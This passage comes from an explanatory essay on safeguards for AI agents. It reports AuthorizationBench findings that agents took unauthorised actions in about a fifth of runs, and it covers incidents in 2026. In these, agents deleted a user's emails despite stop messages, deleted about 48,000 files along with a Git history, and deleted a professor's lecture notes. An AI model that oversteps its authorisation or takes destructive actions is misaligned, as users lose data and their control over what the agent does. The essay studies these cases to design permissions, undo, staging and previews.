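If the designer used a penalty instead of a rule, the policy could learn to skip the password. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for asking and 500 points for sending money to an impostor. The policy would then score better on average by not asking whenever its estimated chance of an impostor was below 0.2%, and a skilled impostor would try to sound genuine enough to fall below that threshold. The rule is also easier to check than a learned policy.

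A rule guarantees only the condition it checks. The password helps establish who is calling, but the system can still transfer the wrong amount if the recogniser turns "fifteen" into "fifty". Preventing that requires another rule, such as reading the amount back and waiting for a "yes".

A line in an agent's prompt, such as "confirm before acting", does not guarantee that the agent will confirm first. The rest of the context also affects the model's output, so the model can still generate a command to delete something without confirmation. To block that command reliably, the developer has to build the confirmation requirement into the software that carries out the agent's commands.

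### What agents do when nothing stops them

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents stay within their instructions without outside rules. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has gone too far, even if it then finds the right fix.

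The agent can always finish the task without the unauthorised action, but nothing prevents it from taking that action. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. The rate was almost the same (19.1%) in runs where the agent completed the task, so task success did not indicate restraint.

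Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation on one. This estimate is too pessimistic for everyday use, because their benchmark's tasks come from known failures and include pressures to overstep. But the benchmark counts only the unauthorised actions listed in advance for each task, so it misses any others.

More reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The prospect of harm didn't clearly make the agents more careful either. In 91 pairs of tasks, the unauthorised action directly harmed safety or privacy in only one version. The agents took it 17.9% of the time when it was harmful and 20.8% of the time when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't count on the model to be more careful when a mistake would do more damage.

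Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They took an unauthorised action in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked mainly in tasks where the limit was easy to see.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the limit is obvious in half of the tasks, and agents ask in 50% of those runs and overstep in 10%. In the other tasks the limit is easy to miss, so agents ask in 14% of the runs and overstep in 28%. Suppose also that, within each kind of task, agents overstep equally often whether or not they ask. They would then overstep in 13.9% of all runs with a question and 21.4% of all runs without one. These figures are very close to the real ones, although asking has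 no effect in the example.

To test whether asking makes agents more restrained, researchers could run the same tasks with the option to ask switched on or off at random. They would also need more realistic answers than those in AuthorizationBench, where the simulated user refused every unauthorised action an agent proposed. Real users suffer from approval fatigue and would approve some.

### What went wrong in three reported deletions

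An agent may delete the wrong thing because it misread the request, lost an instruction or misjudged the state of the computer. Tracking a belief over the user's goals helps only in the first case. None of three widely reported deletions in 2026 was clearly caused by a misread request, though the evidence comes mostly from the users' own accounts.

In February, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to." According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Goldman (2026) reports that the test had gone on for weeks. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. The instruction to wait disappeared,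 and the agent began deleting emails.

Yue's own diagnosis, that an instruction was lost in compaction, may be incomplete. She had earlier removed the lines telling the agent to be proactive, but said in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that one might have remained. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored three new messages telling it to stop. It kept executing commands until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

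A hand-written dialogue manager would have been less likely to lose the instruction. The flowchart systems that Williams describes kept a separate value for whether the caller had confirmed something. Shortening the conversation can't erase such a value, and a rule can block every deletion until the value changes to "yes".

The September case involved many more files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The story rests on a Reddit post that the developer has since removed, so the details are hard to check. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment for stock-options analysis software. The environment contained junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored somewhere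 else. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history.

According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the user had told the agent to change only the copy. The agent may have understood this, but if this account is right, it misjudged the state of the computer. If it had asked "Shall I rebuild the test copy?", the user would have said "yes" and lost the same files.

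Two cases from August, both reported by Tom's Hardware, appear to be of the same kind. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

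The cause of the November case is unknown. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude's admission: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." A Chinese report, Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), adds that Claude had found one wrong page reference and had not edited the notes.

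Claude's message suggests that it understood the task, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. Cross notes that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it reached the files. Without a record of the commands, no one can tell whether Claude misread the request, lost an instruction or mistook the files for something else.

### Choosing safeguards by reversibility

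The cause of a mistake is often unclear even afterwards, so it makes sense to choose safeguards based on what an action could do, and mainly on whether someone can reverse it.

| Action | Can someone reverse it? | Safeguard | When the user has to wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading files or suggesting changes | Nothing changes, but private information may leak | Narrow permissions | When the task needs more access |
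| Editing or deleting files that have a separate backup | Yes, while the backup lasts | Undo | After a mistake |
| Sending a message or placing an order | Often only before it goes out | Staged action, with time to cancel | During the delay |
| Transferring money or erasing the only copy of a file | Rarely | Preview and approval, which a rule enforces | Until they have answered |

**Narrower permissions** limit the damage whatever the cause of the mistake. Yue wanted suggestions, which only required the agent to read the inbox. Without permission to delete emails, it couldn't have deleted any even after losing its instruction. In the September case, if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete the live files, Windows would have blocked the deletion even when the agent reached them through a junction.

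Permissions should cover reading too. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user wanted a sales or budget target from the agent's workspace, and a Gemini model searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. The benchmark can't show how many such actions tighter permissions would prevent, because it deliberately leaves those actions possible. The case for permissions is based on how they work and on incidents like this one.

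Checking a permission takes a computer almost no time, but a task that needs access the agent doesn't have must wait for the user. If this happens in one task in ten and the user takes two minutes to respond, the average delay is 12 seconds per task. However, a user who has gone to lunch may return to find that the agent stopped after a minute. Permissions also help less when the agent needs to change the files at risk, since a program that can rewrite a document can usually ruin it.

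**Undo** covers that gap, and the November case is the best evidence for it. Baude recovered every file through Dropbox, which had kept its own copies. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't alter it. The developer in September had a Git repository that could have restored the files, but the agent damaged it too.

Making copies adds little delay to ordinary work, and software can act without asking at a lower level of certainty when the action can be reversed. Most of the extra work comes after a mistake, when someone has to find out what changed and restore it. They can only do this if the mistake is noticed before the backup expires. Claude told Baude what it had deleted, but a user might not notice for months that a single email had been archived. The software should therefore keep its own list of every change.

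An agent that makes a mistake shouldn't repair it unsupervised. In the August home directory case, the agent wiped everything while trying to undo an earlier error. Claude handled this better in November when, according to Sina, it asked whether Baude could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try.

**Staged action** suits messages and orders, which are hard to take back once sent. For example, the agent holds an email in the outbox for ten minutes, then sends it unless the user has cancelled it. The delay works like an implicit confirmation, which users often fail to correct when it is wrong. Many users won't look at the outbox at all, so a delay is poor protection for anything serious.

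Delaying each order slows a task more when the steps must happen in sequence. Three unrelated orders, each with a ten-minute delay, can wait at the same time, so the delays add only ten minutes. If each order depends on the one before, such as a flight, then a hotel, then a car, the delays add up to half an hour.

Working on a copy is another form of staging, and in principle it delays only the final step, when the user accepts the changes. The September case shows that the copy has to be truly separate from the original. Yue's test inbox had a different weakness. It was too small to trigger the compaction that caused the problem. Moving from the test inbox to 100 real emails and then to 1,000 might have revealed the problem while fewer emails were at risk.

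**A preview** shows exactly what an action will do, and the action runs only after approval. The preview should come from a program that examines the real files, because an agent that is mistaken about what is on the computer will also describe its action wrongly. In September, a program that followed the same junctions would have listed about 48,000 files, many of them outside the copy.

A limit on the number of files deleted can also stop an agent automatically. The agent deleted about 468 files per second, so a limit of 100 would have stopped it in roughly a fifth of a second. A person who took ten seconds to react would have lost nearly 4,700 files.

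The evidence that people read previews is indirect. It comes mainly from Claude Code users, who reject plans much more often than single permission requests. A preview also takes the most time, because the agent can't go on with that action until the user answers. Checking 40 deletions one at a time, at 30 seconds each, takes 20 minutes, while checking a single list of all 40 might take two or three.

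A developer can reduce the waiting by changing the order of the work. An agent that runs overnight could finish everything that is easy to reverse, leave payments and permanent deletions until the end, and list them for the user to approve in the morning. Baude would then have come back from lunch to find the files still there and a question about whether to delete them.
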